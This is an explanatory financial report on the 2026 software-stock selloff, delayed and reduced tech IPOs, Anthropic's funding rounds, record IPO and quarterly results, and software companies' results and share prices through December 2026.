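1. The company sends a draft of its accounts, risks and plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Anthropic (2026) did this confidentially on 1 June.
2. It publishes the filing. Anthropic's came out in late October without a price or a number of shares, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO*.
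3. The company and its banks, called underwriters, announce a price range and collect orders from investors. Anthropic's range was $70 to $78. By 12 November it had orders for several times the shares on offer, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported.
4. They set a single price, usually the evening before trading begins. Anthropic chose $83.
5. Trading starts. The underwriters may also have an option to buy extra shares at the offer price.

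The price range depends heavily on what investors pay for similar listed companies. Liftoff's closest peer, AppLovin, traded at 40 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) when Liftoff launched its offering, according to IFR's *Software 'shitstorm' grounds Liftoff listing* (2026). Liftoff asked for 17.6 times, or 44% of AppLovin's multiple, which valued Liftoff at $6.6 billion. By the end of the week, AppLovin's multiple had fallen to 29. The table shows what Liftoff would have raised if investors had insisted on the same 44%.

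| | At launch | After the selloff |
|---|---|---|
| AppLovin's multiple | 40 | 29 |
| Liftoff's multiple, at 44% of AppLovin's | 17.6 | 12.8 |
| Value of Liftoff's business | $6.6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Price per share | $28 | $20.30 |
| Raised by selling 25.4 million shares | $711 million | $516 million |

Liftoff would have had to sell about 35 million shares to raise the original $711 million at the lower price, leaving its existing owners with less of the company. The table also excludes debt. If Liftoff had owed $1.6 billion, for example, the same fall in the multiple would have cut the share price to about $18 and the proceeds to about $450 million.

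Unstable prices caused a separate problem for Liftoff, because even if it had accepted a lower price, investors could not have been confident that the shares would hold it on the first day. Its range of $26 to $30 allowed for a move of about 7% either side of the middle. IFR called the range intentionally wide, but AppLovin's multiple had dropped by more than a quarter.

### Postponed and reduced offerings

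Three companies that presented themselves as technology businesses changed their IPO plans in February. *Companies rethink IPOs in 2026 as market volatility tests valuations* (Srivastava, Kalita and Basil, 2026) gives the terms for Agibank, a Brazilian financial technology company.

| Company | First terms | Final terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liftoff Mobile | 25.4 million shares at $26–30 | Unchanged | Postponed on 5 February, withdrew on 17 February |
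| Clear Street, a broker built on cloud software | 23.8 million shares at $40–44 | 13 million shares at $26–28 | Postponed on 12 February, withdrew on 19 February |
| Agibank | 43.6 million shares at $15–18 | 20 million shares at $12 | Raised $240 million; shares down nearly 15% by 19 February |

Liftoff and Clear Street both blamed market conditions. Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, which researches new listings, said he was often skeptical of that explanation but believed it this time, according to CFO Brew's *Software sell-off disrupts February IPOs* (2026).

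Liftoff is the clearest case of damage from the selloff. Its existing customers had increased their spending by 24% over the year, and AI agents did not obviously threaten its business of placing ads in apps. The fall in its closest peer's value was enough to hurt it. One banker told IFR that the sales pitch for Liftoff had changed within days, from its being cheaper than its peers to its being different from them.

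Clear Street cut its proposed share price by about 36% and the number of shares by 45%, which reduced the offering by 65%, from $1 billion to $351 million at the middle of each range. Renaissance Capital's *Capital markets platform Clear Street Group slashes proposed deal size by 65%* (2026) reported that the fund manager BlackRock was still indicating interest in buying $200 million of shares. That would have been more than half of the reduced total, but Clear Street called off the offering hours later.

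*Prime Broker Pulls IPO After 40% Valuation Cut* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that investors had objected to Clear Street's valuation before the cut, and that the company had helped arrange share sales for businesses that hold cryptocurrency, whose prices had also fallen. In *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (Smith, 2026), Renaissance's chief executive, Smith, named volatile markets as the main cause, followed by fear that competitors would use AI to catch up. Smith also mentioned a weak fourth quarter and the lack of an obvious peer for comparison.

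Agibank's reduced offering is weaker evidence of AI's effect on listings. Shares in PicPay, another Brazilian financial technology company, had fallen about 20% since listing in January, which gave investors a more direct reason to be wary. Some other new shares had also fallen before Anthropic released its plugins. The cryptocurrency company BitGo listed on 21 January and lost 19% in two days.

Rank One Computing, a small company that makes facial-recognition software, did list in February. It increased the size of its offering and priced it near the top of the range, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026). But it raised only $24 million, about 3% of the most Liftoff had hoped to raise.

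### Companies that went ahead

Seven ordinary companies listed in the US in the week of the selloff, one of the busiest weeks for listings in four years. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* gives their terms and returns by Friday 6 February.

| Company | Business | Raised | Price compared with range | Return by 6 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veradermics | Hair-loss drug | $256 million | Above it | +126% |
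| SpyGlass Pharma | Eye treatments | $150 million | Middle | +65% |
| Forgent Power Solutions | Electrical equipment | $1.5 billion | Middle | +25% |
| Once Upon a Farm | Baby food | $198 million | Middle | +17% |
| Bob's Discount Furniture | Furniture shops | $331 million | Bottom | −3% |
| AgomAb Therapeutics | Drugs for scarred tissue | $200 million | Middle | −8% |
| Eikon Therapeutics | Cancer drugs | $381 million | Top | −20% |

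Forgent, Eikon and Bob's all began trading on 5 February, the day Liftoff pulled out of its IPO, according to *This Mobile App Marketing Firm Is Holding Off an IPO for Now* (Moyer, 2026). A general refusal to buy new shares therefore cannot explain why Liftoff did not go public.

Buyers were still selective outside technology. Bob's went public at about 8 times forecast EBITDA, while two furniture competitors traded at 10 and 11 times. Forgent got a slightly higher multiple than its peers, perhaps partly because it sells equipment to data centers. The power-plant builder SOLV Energy gained 29% after listing the following week, also helped by demand from data centers. Kennedy thought 2026 was becoming "the year of the AI-resistant IPO", but Forgent and SOLV would suffer if spending on AI fell.

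In February, 13 companies raised $4.4 billion, twice the ten-year average for the month, according to Renaissance Capital (2026). Forgent raised about a third of that.

The selloff may have had more effect on later listings. New IPO filings fell from February to March, which had happened only one other time since at least 2015, during the COVID-19 period. Shari Mager of the accounting firm KPMG said the software selloff had put the market in "wait-and-see mode" (ION Analytics, 2026). The war in the Middle East also unsettled investors in March, so the selloff was only part of the reason.

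### Visma and sales to private equity

The largest software listing to be delayed was Visma's in London. Visma, a Norwegian business software supplier controlled by the private equity firm Hg, had been considering an offering in the first half of 2026 that could have valued it at more than €20 billion. During the selloff, people close to the plans said it might wait until the second half of the year, according to Sharecast News' *Software firm Visma may delay plans for London listing* (2026). Private Equity Wire's *Hg-backed Visma pushes London IPO to 2027* (2026) later reported a delay to 2027.

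Hg could wait because it was a long-term owner and did not need the listing to keep Visma running. Hg and other investors moved about 30 Visma subsidiaries into a new company, Norvato. Private Equity Wire reported that they had first planned the move as preparation for the listing.

Companies could not easily sell privately instead of going public. Private equity buyers also compare prices with those of listed companies, and the market for new leveraged loans to software companies had stalled. PE News' *The software referendum* (2026) described deals for SaaS companies in early March as "largely on pause".

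Some buyers thought the shares had become too cheap. Holden Spaht of Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm that specializes in software, said the selloff could be "a really exceptional buying opportunity" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Thoma Bravo Seeks Software Bargains in Ongoing SaaSpocalypse* (2026). But owners who agreed that prices were too low had a good reason not to sell. Other buyers and sellers could not agree on a price. A lawyer told ION Analytics (2026) that some sellers launched sales and then pulled them, and that some buyers backed out after winning exclusive talks.

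The total value of software deals reached $623 billion in the first half of 2026, up about 65% from a year earlier. However, $187 billion of that was funding for OpenAI and Anthropic, which was investment in AI companies rather than sales of software firms. Without those two deals, the total grew about 15%, and a few other large transactions may account for much of that growth.

Private equity firms accumulate more unsold companies when they delay sales. S&P Global (2026) reported that by April, these firms had held more than 27% of their North American software companies for at least five years and about 11% for at least seven.

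### SpaceX, Anthropic and ordinary software companies

The market for very large offerings opened in June, when the rocket and satellite company SpaceX raised $75 billion. Anthropic's offering in November overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

Anthropic set its IPO price on 18 November, $5 above the top of its range. Reports of how much it raised differ because they include different share sales. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026).

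| What the total includes | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Main offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| With the underwriters' extra shares | 1.127 billion | $93.5 billion |
| With a private sale to seven companies | 1.44 billion | $119.5 billion |

Nearly $2 billion of the main offering went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so they gain when Anthropic spends more on AI. Their $26 billion investment therefore shows less about how ordinary investors valued the shares than the public offering does.

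Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. This implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower value at a higher share price, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. This lower count probably leaves out shares not yet issued.

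Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just above $97, up 17% from the offer price, even though the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 8.5% the next day, which left them about 7% above the offer price but a fifth below the opening price.

Anthropic had no close listed peer and sold its shares in a falling market. Smith had given both as reasons for Clear Street's failure, so neither prevents a listing if enough investors want the company. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

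For ordinary software companies, the evidence consists mostly of plans to list. Liftoff filed publicly again in April. Renaissance Capital's *Advertising mobile app software Liftoff Mobile refiles* (2026) estimated the offering at $700 million, almost the same size as before. A filing shows that the owners hoped to list, but it does not commit any investor to buy shares. Visma's plans were still "in limbo" in mid-year, according to ION Analytics.

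The recovery in software shares from July to September removed part of the obstacle to going public, because it raised the multiples investors would use for comparison. Software companies still have to convince investors that they sell more than something "a startup with a few developers and Claude can replicate", as Kennedy put it. Rank One's small offering and Anthropic's enormous one do not show that a mid-sized subscription business could convince them.

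### Selling other shares to buy Anthropic

Fund managers reportedly sold software shares in November to make room for Anthropic's. A fully invested $10 billion fund that wants to put 1% of its money in Anthropic has to sell $100 million of something else. It might choose software shares because it already has enough technology in its portfolio, or because it expects Anthropic to take software companies' customers.

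Selling to pay for the public offering is an unlikely explanation for a large fall across the sector, because the amounts were too small. Even if investors had funded the whole $93.5 billion offering by selling shares in the software index, they would have sold less than 2% of the index's value at its 4 February low. If they had sold in proportion to their holdings, and software made up 10% of those holdings, they would have sold about $9 billion of software shares, or less than 0.2% of the index. Concentrated selling over a few days can move prices by more than these percentages. But some buyers used spare cash, and Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

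In the best-documented example, Cathie Wood's firm ARK sold Nvidia shares and bought $78 million of Anthropic's, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Cathie Wood Sold Nvidia and Bought $78 Million of Anthropic at IPO*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, puts the purchase at $90.8 million. Both figures fit a holding of about 936,000 shares, one valued at the offer price and the other at the first day's close.

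Chipmakers fell hardest in the days around the listing. *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost about 14% and AMD about 13% on 20 November. The wider fall had begun before Anthropic listed, and Nvidia also faced a reported US investigation into its accounting. State Street's clients were moving from chips to software, the opposite of what the report about software would suggest.

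Technology shares had also risen in October when Anthropic published its filing (Hedgeweek's *AI stocks rally as Anthropic IPO filing revives technology trade* (2026)). If investors had expected heavy selling of other shares to pay for the offering, the filing should have pushed prices down, unless its good news about AI outweighed that concern. Individual managers may well have sold Salesforce or Adobe to buy Anthropic, but chip shares are a more likely source of the money.

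## Anthropic's funding, revenue and business customers

On 12 February 2026, nine months before its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from private investors in its Series G funding round. GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the round, which valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Software shares fell again the same day.

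The $380 billion is a "post-money" valuation, meaning it includes the $30 billion of new cash. The investors therefore valued the existing business at $350 billion and bought 7.9% of the company. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, employees could also sell $5–6 billion of their own shares that month at a valuation of about $350 billion, though Anthropic received none of that money.

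Blackstone and TPG also invested, a week after worries about their loans to software companies had pushed down shares linked to them. A stake in Anthropic offsets some of the risk on those loans, since it should gain value if the borrowers lose customers to AI. But the investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the selloff began, so the round is weak evidence of how they responded to it.

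### Run-rate revenue and booked revenue

Anthropic announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion along with the funding. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year, so Anthropic was taking in about $1.2 billion a month. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

A fast-growing company can inflate this measure by choosing a good month, but the accounts Anthropic published in the autumn largely support its figures. In the table, the booked revenue comes from Sacra, the figure for the end of 2025 from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, and the August figure from Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

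| Period | Booked revenue | Booked revenue scaled to a year | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | – | About $9 billion at the end of the year |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion on 12 February |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | More than $65 billion in August |

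Claude Code, the agent for programmers, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of the $14 billion run-rate, and that figure had more than doubled since the start of the year. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, up from a dozen two years earlier. The number of such customers later passed 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*.

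In February Anthropic still had less revenue than the largest companies whose shares investors were selling. Its revenue of $14 billion was about a third of Salesforce's yearly $41.5 billion. It was nearly twice that of Thomson Reuters, whose revenue of $1.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $7.3 billion a year, and almost three times that of Snowflake, a data-management company with quarterly revenue of $1.21 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake’s stock slips on slowing sales as it expands Anthropic deal* (2025). By the third quarter Anthropic had overtaken Salesforce, with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, over 60% more than Salesforce's average quarter in the year to January.

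Investors in the Series G valued Anthropic at about 27 times its run-rate revenue, while the median company in Clouded Judgement's list of cloud-software shares traded at 4.1 times next year's revenue. Growth accounts for much of the gap. The February valuation was less than 12 times the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026.

### The launch of 24 February

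The day after IBM's shares fell 13%, Anthropic released ten more plugins for Cowork. According to Allwork.Space's *Anthropic pushes AI deeper into white collar work* (2026), some could review deals for investment bankers, analyze portfolios for wealth managers and adapt onboarding materials to an employer's tone and policies. Others covered private equity, engineering and design.

Anthropic also added connectors to other companies' products, including Google Workspace, DocuSign, FactSet, MSCI, LegalZoom, WordPress and Harvey (Benzinga, 2026). Salesforce's Slack, LSEG and S&P Global built their own plugins for customers they shared with Anthropic. Shares in LegalZoom, LSEG and FactSet had been among those that fell most on 3 February.

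FactSet rose 5% on the news and DocuSign nearly 6%, according to Legal Era's *Anthropic publicizes new AI tools weeks after legal plug-in spurred market rout*. Fintool (2026) reported an 11.8% gain for Thomson Reuters, whose AI agents for lawyers Anthropic presented at the event. The software fund IGV rose only 1.9%, according to Reuters, so most of the partners' gains did not come from a general rebound in software shares.

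The connectors gave investors a reason to think that customers would keep paying the partners. According to an anonymous summary of the launch on longform.social, Claude can get data from the financial-data partners only if the user's employer has paid for it. If an analyst's employer cancels FactSet, for example, the analyst can no longer use Claude to get a company's past earnings from FactSet.

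At a 10% discount rate, raising expected yearly growth from 4% to 4.5% adds 9% to a company's value. The partners' gains did not make up for their earlier losses, though. Thomson Reuters shares fell 15.8% on 3 February and needed to gain 18.8% to recover that loss.

A deal with Anthropic had not always lifted a company's shares. Snowflake announced one in December 2025, on the same evening as its quarterly results, and its shares fell because the results disappointed some investors. Few people then feared that Claude would replace Snowflake, so investors had little need for reassurance from the deal.

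### Supplier or competitor

Scott White, Anthropic's head of enterprise products, presented the company as a supplier. He said Claude was not meant to take over every workflow and that partners would add their own expertise and customer relationships, Longport reported. Some partners had a direct interest in Anthropic's success. Salesforce owned a stake in Anthropic that Sacra values at about $5 billion, and Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's developer tools to build an agent for its CoCounsel product.

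There is also good evidence for the other reading, that Anthropic competes with its own customers. In November 2026 Forbes reported that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, had moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Cursor, whose programming tools compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, had built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download and adapt. That gave Cursor an alternative to buying from Anthropic. Sacra describes both cases.

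Whether a partner gains or loses from Claude probably depends on what it sells. Claude has no licensed market data, so FactSet can gain from a connector. Spellbook sells contract review, which Claude can do without Spellbook. Investors who bought DocuSign, FactSet and Salesforce together on 24 February treated very different businesses alike, much as they had when they sold them.

### Later funding and sales through other companies

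Anthropic raised another $65 billion on 28 May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Excluding the new cash, the business was valued at $900 billion, about 2.4 times its February valuation. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led this Series H round. An Altimeter employee writes the newsletter Clouded Judgement, so its opinions on software and AI come from someone whose firm has a large stake in Anthropic, though readers can check its tables of multiples against market prices.

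Large companies can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A company that already has a contract with one of the three can buy Claude that way without approving a new supplier. But the cloud companies also sell competing models. Google is an investor in Anthropic, one of its largest suppliers of computing power and a direct rival.

Consultancies install Claude and adapt it to a client's systems. PwC (2026) announced on 24 February that it would help clients use Anthropic's plugins, starting with finance departments, healthcare and life sciences. It later reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Deloitte made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its own employees. Anthropic set aside an initial $100 million to train and support such partners. Snowflake's deal with Anthropic, worth $200 million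 over several years, includes joint sales to large companies.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September. These customers accounted for 74% of revenue over that period, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other roughly 40 million customers paid an average of about $230 each.

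Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of 900%, compared with a median of 108% for listed cloud-software companies in January. A subscription business could not match that growth by adding seats, because few employers increase their staff ninefold. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from usage charges, which rise as customers give Claude more work.

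Usage can also fall quickly. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet counted as revenue, equal to about ten weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate, while Salesforce had about 21 months of revenue under contract. Investors who moved from subscription companies to Anthropic gave up most of the predictability they had paid for. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue, and it estimated that another 5–7% came from customers it might have to cut off for breaking its rules.

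### Third-quarter results and spending commitments

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November in an amended filing for its listing. Most of the figures in the table come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the computing costs come from Tully and Sacra.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
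| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The operating loss includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion. The increase in computing costs is the more serious problem. Anthropic had run short of capacity and bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Computing costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before, though that figure covers both developing new models and serving customers.

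The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but almost $22 billion of it was an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes become more valuable as the shares do, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months.

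Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slower growth partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and a strong new model from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Sacra, however, estimated that run-rate revenue rose 23% in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

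Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. It has to pay $69.8 billion of this by the end of September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Another $378 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That is about $116 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support those payments, three times its third-quarter pace.

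Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, had estimated that Anthropic's value would drop from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. The $447.5 billion due by then is well below that threshold, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments not included in that figure. If all of it fell due before 2031, Anthropic would be close to the threshold.

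### Which budgets paid for Claude

Anthropic's growth would confirm the fear behind the selloff if customers cancelled other software to pay for Claude. They could also have paid for it by employing fewer people or by increasing their total spending. The evidence is limited, but it best supports increased spending, mostly on programming.

Anthropic's revenue over the year to September was $35.3 billion, equal to 11% of the $318 billion that customers worldwide spent on SaaS in 2025. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, about $8.8 billion, came from customers who replaced SaaS subscriptions with Claude, the loss to SaaS companies would depend on Claude's price. If Claude cost as much as the software it replaced, they would have lost less than 3% of their sales, which would be hard to notice in a market that forecasters expected to grow by 16% a year. If Claude cost a quarter as much, they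 would have lost $35 billion, or 11%. Software companies' losses to Anthropic therefore can't be calculated from its revenue alone.

Anthropic was earning little from office workers, the group whose software seats investors worried about in February. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that users at large companies who did not write code spent less than $75 a month on average. Even if all 470,000 Deloitte employees spent $75 a month, Anthropic would earn $423 million a year from them, about 1% of its revenue. Cowork was spreading faster than Claude Code had at the same age, so office workers' share of revenue may grow.

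Part of Anthropic's revenue came from software companies that build on Claude, such as Harvey. Their payments to Anthropic reduce their profit margins, even if their sales are rising.

Claude appears to have competed with software for customers' budgets. The Information reported that businesses were pressing software suppliers for shorter contracts as their Anthropic costs mounted. Shorter contracts let customers leave sooner, though they don't immediately reduce a supplier's revenue. Anthropic also took business from other AI companies. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, surveyed 495 US decision-makers and estimated that Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models had risen from 12% in 2023 to 40% in late 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

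The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market exceeded $30 trillion, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). That is almost 100 times what customers spend on SaaS, so it makes sense only if most of it is pay for human work. Customers' savings had been far smaller. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%, according to *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026). Customers were also questioning the size of their Claude bills, which suggests that many were paying for Claude on top of their existing staff and software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

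Anthropic's published figures divide revenue by customer size and type of charge, but not by which of the customer's budgets it came from. Customers' own accounts might not settle the question either. A company could buy Claude for its programmers, leave two jobs unfilled and put off buying a new sales system in the same year. Its payments to Anthropic would appear under research costs, and nobody could tell from them which savings, if any, came from using Claude.

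## Software companies' results and share prices from March to December 2026

By early December 2026, software companies' results showed no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. Such losses should eventually appear in the results if customers were cancelling software to pay for AI agents. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday all reported slightly more revenue in the autumn than analysts had expected. But each also forecast slower growth in its sales or its contracts, and investors sold the shares.

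### The April low and the October high

Software shares fell sharply again in April, after Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos. It limited access because the model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On Thursday 9 April the software index fell 3.1%, which left it down nearly 26% for the year, according to *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (Chauhan and Carew, 2026). Atlassian, Workday, Adobe, Salesforce and Intuit lost between 3.7% and 6.8%.

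Michael O'Rourke of the broker JonesTrading thought Mythos had exposed weaknesses in existing software and shown how fast AI was improving compared with older software companies. Only the second point resembles the fear behind the February selloff, because a model that finds security flaws does not obviously take customers from a company that sells payroll or tax software. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said investors were returning to their earlier worries about AI and private credit.

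Sunil reported that the index reached its low that month, more than 26% below its level in late January. After its strongest quarter since 2020, it rose another 1.3% on 6 October to its highest level since November 2025. Reversing a 26% loss takes a 35% gain, so the index had risen at least 35% in about six months. It was still below its October 2025 peak.

*US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) linked the recovery to a sharp rise in earnings expectations. At the end of March analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8% in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6%. That raises expected profits for 2026 by only about 6%. Share prices also tend to rise as profits grow, and at 20% a year, six months of growth adds nearly 10%. The higher forecasts and the six months of growth together account for about half of the gain. The rest probably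 came from a higher price-to-earnings multiple, meaning that investors had become more confident about later years.

### Cybersecurity gains and ServiceNow's losses

By October, the share prices of CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all at least doubled since the start of the year. Investors had sold CrowdStrike shares in February because of Claude Code Security, and again on 9 April because of Mythos. That morning CrowdStrike, Okta and SentinelOne fell between 4.7% and 7.7%. Zscaler fell 8.6%, partly because the broker BTIG had downgraded it.

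Investors later drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos, that companies need to spend more on protection if AI can find thousands of flaws. According to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check on how software stocks are* (2026), William Blair analyst Jonathan Ho said investors had gone from seeing cybersecurity as "threatened" by AI to seeing it as a "critical requirement for AI adoption". This is the clearest case of investors misjudging who would lose from AI. It is weak evidence that they also misjudged Salesforce or Workday, because more capable attackers don't give employers a reason to buy more licenses for sales or payroll software.

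The software index includes large cybersecurity companies, so their gains can hide losses elsewhere in it. The table gives an invented example, in which only Microsoft's weight is close to the real figure of about 55% in February.

| Group | Weight at the start | Return | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 55% | 0% | 0 points |
| Cybersecurity companies | 9% | +100% | +9 points |
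| All other companies | 36% | −25% | −9 points |
| Whole index | 100% | 0% | 0 points |

The index is unchanged, although most of its members have lost a quarter of their value. The cybersecurity companies now make up 18% of it, so changes in their share prices affect it twice as much as before.

On 27 August an equal-weighted software index was heading for its highest monthly close ever, according to Daily Chartbook's *The equally weighted Software Index is working on its highest monthly close* (2026). Because the index gives every company the same weight, the recovery did not depend on Microsoft. But an equal-weighted index can rise even when most of its companies fall. If three companies in an index of 30 double, they add 10 percentage points, enough to offset an 11% loss at each of the other 27.

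ServiceNow's shares had one of the worst years among large software companies. They closed at $87.61 on 20 November, down 42.8% for the year, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). On 26 November, the S&P 500's software companies as a group were down only slightly for the year. ServiceNow's revenue was about a fifth higher than a year earlier, so the ratio of its share price to its revenue had more than halved.

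### The autumn results

ServiceNow, Workday and Salesforce reported results between 28 October and 2 December. The table includes contracted revenue for the next twelve months, which companies call current remaining performance obligations. This measure usually reflects lost customers sooner than revenue does, because it includes the months after a contract ends only once the customer has renewed.

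| | ServiceNow | Workday | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 30 September | 31 October | 31 October |
| Revenue | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue growth over a year | 20.5% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Forecast growth for the next quarter | 21.5% (subscriptions) | 10% (subscriptions) | 8–10% |
| Growth in twelve-month contracted revenue | 21%, forecast to slow to 18.5% | Not included | 14%, forecast to slow to 9% |
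| Fall in the shares after the results | 19% | 7% | More than 10%, after hours |

ServiceNow's subscription revenue grew by 21% in the last quarter of 2025, before the selloff, and the company forecast growth of 21.5% for the last quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026) reports a forecast that growth in contracted revenue would slow from 21% to 18.5%, excluding currency changes. If contracted revenue grows more slowly than subscription revenue, subscription revenue growth is likely to slow later.

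ServiceNow's shares were down more than 24% at one point on 29 October after it reported results, according to 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Workday lost more than 6% and Salesforce more than 4% in the same session, although neither had announced results.

ServiceNow's net income had also fallen by about 45%, and its operating margin had dropped from 17% to 9.5%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the lower margin to acquisition costs. Buying the security company Armis earlier in the year had added to ServiceNow's debt costs and probably to its growth. The weak profit is therefore poor evidence that AI was hurting the business, but the 21.5% forecast probably overstates how fast ServiceNow's older products were growing.

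Workday's subscription revenue grew by 12.8% and its operating margin rose from 10.7% to 12.1%, according to AiSeek's *Workday Q3 FY2027 revenue climbs 11.2% to $2.705 billion* (2026). Riley (2026), in *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*, attributed the fall in Workday's shares to its forecast of 10% growth. Ehsan (2026), in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*, suggested that the finance chief's remark about early renewals may also have contributed.

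Early renewals can make contracted revenue look stronger than it is. Suppose a customer pays $12 million a year and has three months left on its contract. The contract adds $3 million to the supplier's contracted revenue for the next twelve months. If the customer renews early for another year or more, the contract adds $12 million instead of $3 million, although the customer is buying nothing new. The supplier then has fewer renewals to report the following year.

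Workday's AI products brought in nearly $150 million of new annual contract value in the quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Workday Q3 2027* (2026). Over the past year, Workday's annualized subscription revenue had grown by an average of about $290 million a quarter. If customers bought the AI products in addition to its other products, AI now accounts for roughly half of Workday's growth. AI would then be a valuable new business for Workday, but the older products would be growing slowly. The comparison is rough because some newly signed contracts had not yet produced revenue.

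### Salesforce's report of 2 December

Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading after it reported its quarterly results, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Revenue was $11.63 billion, compared with the $11.47 billion analysts had expected, and adjusted earnings were $4.14 a share, compared with an expected $3.44. Before the report, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson had told MarketWatch that even modestly better results than expected should lift the shares.

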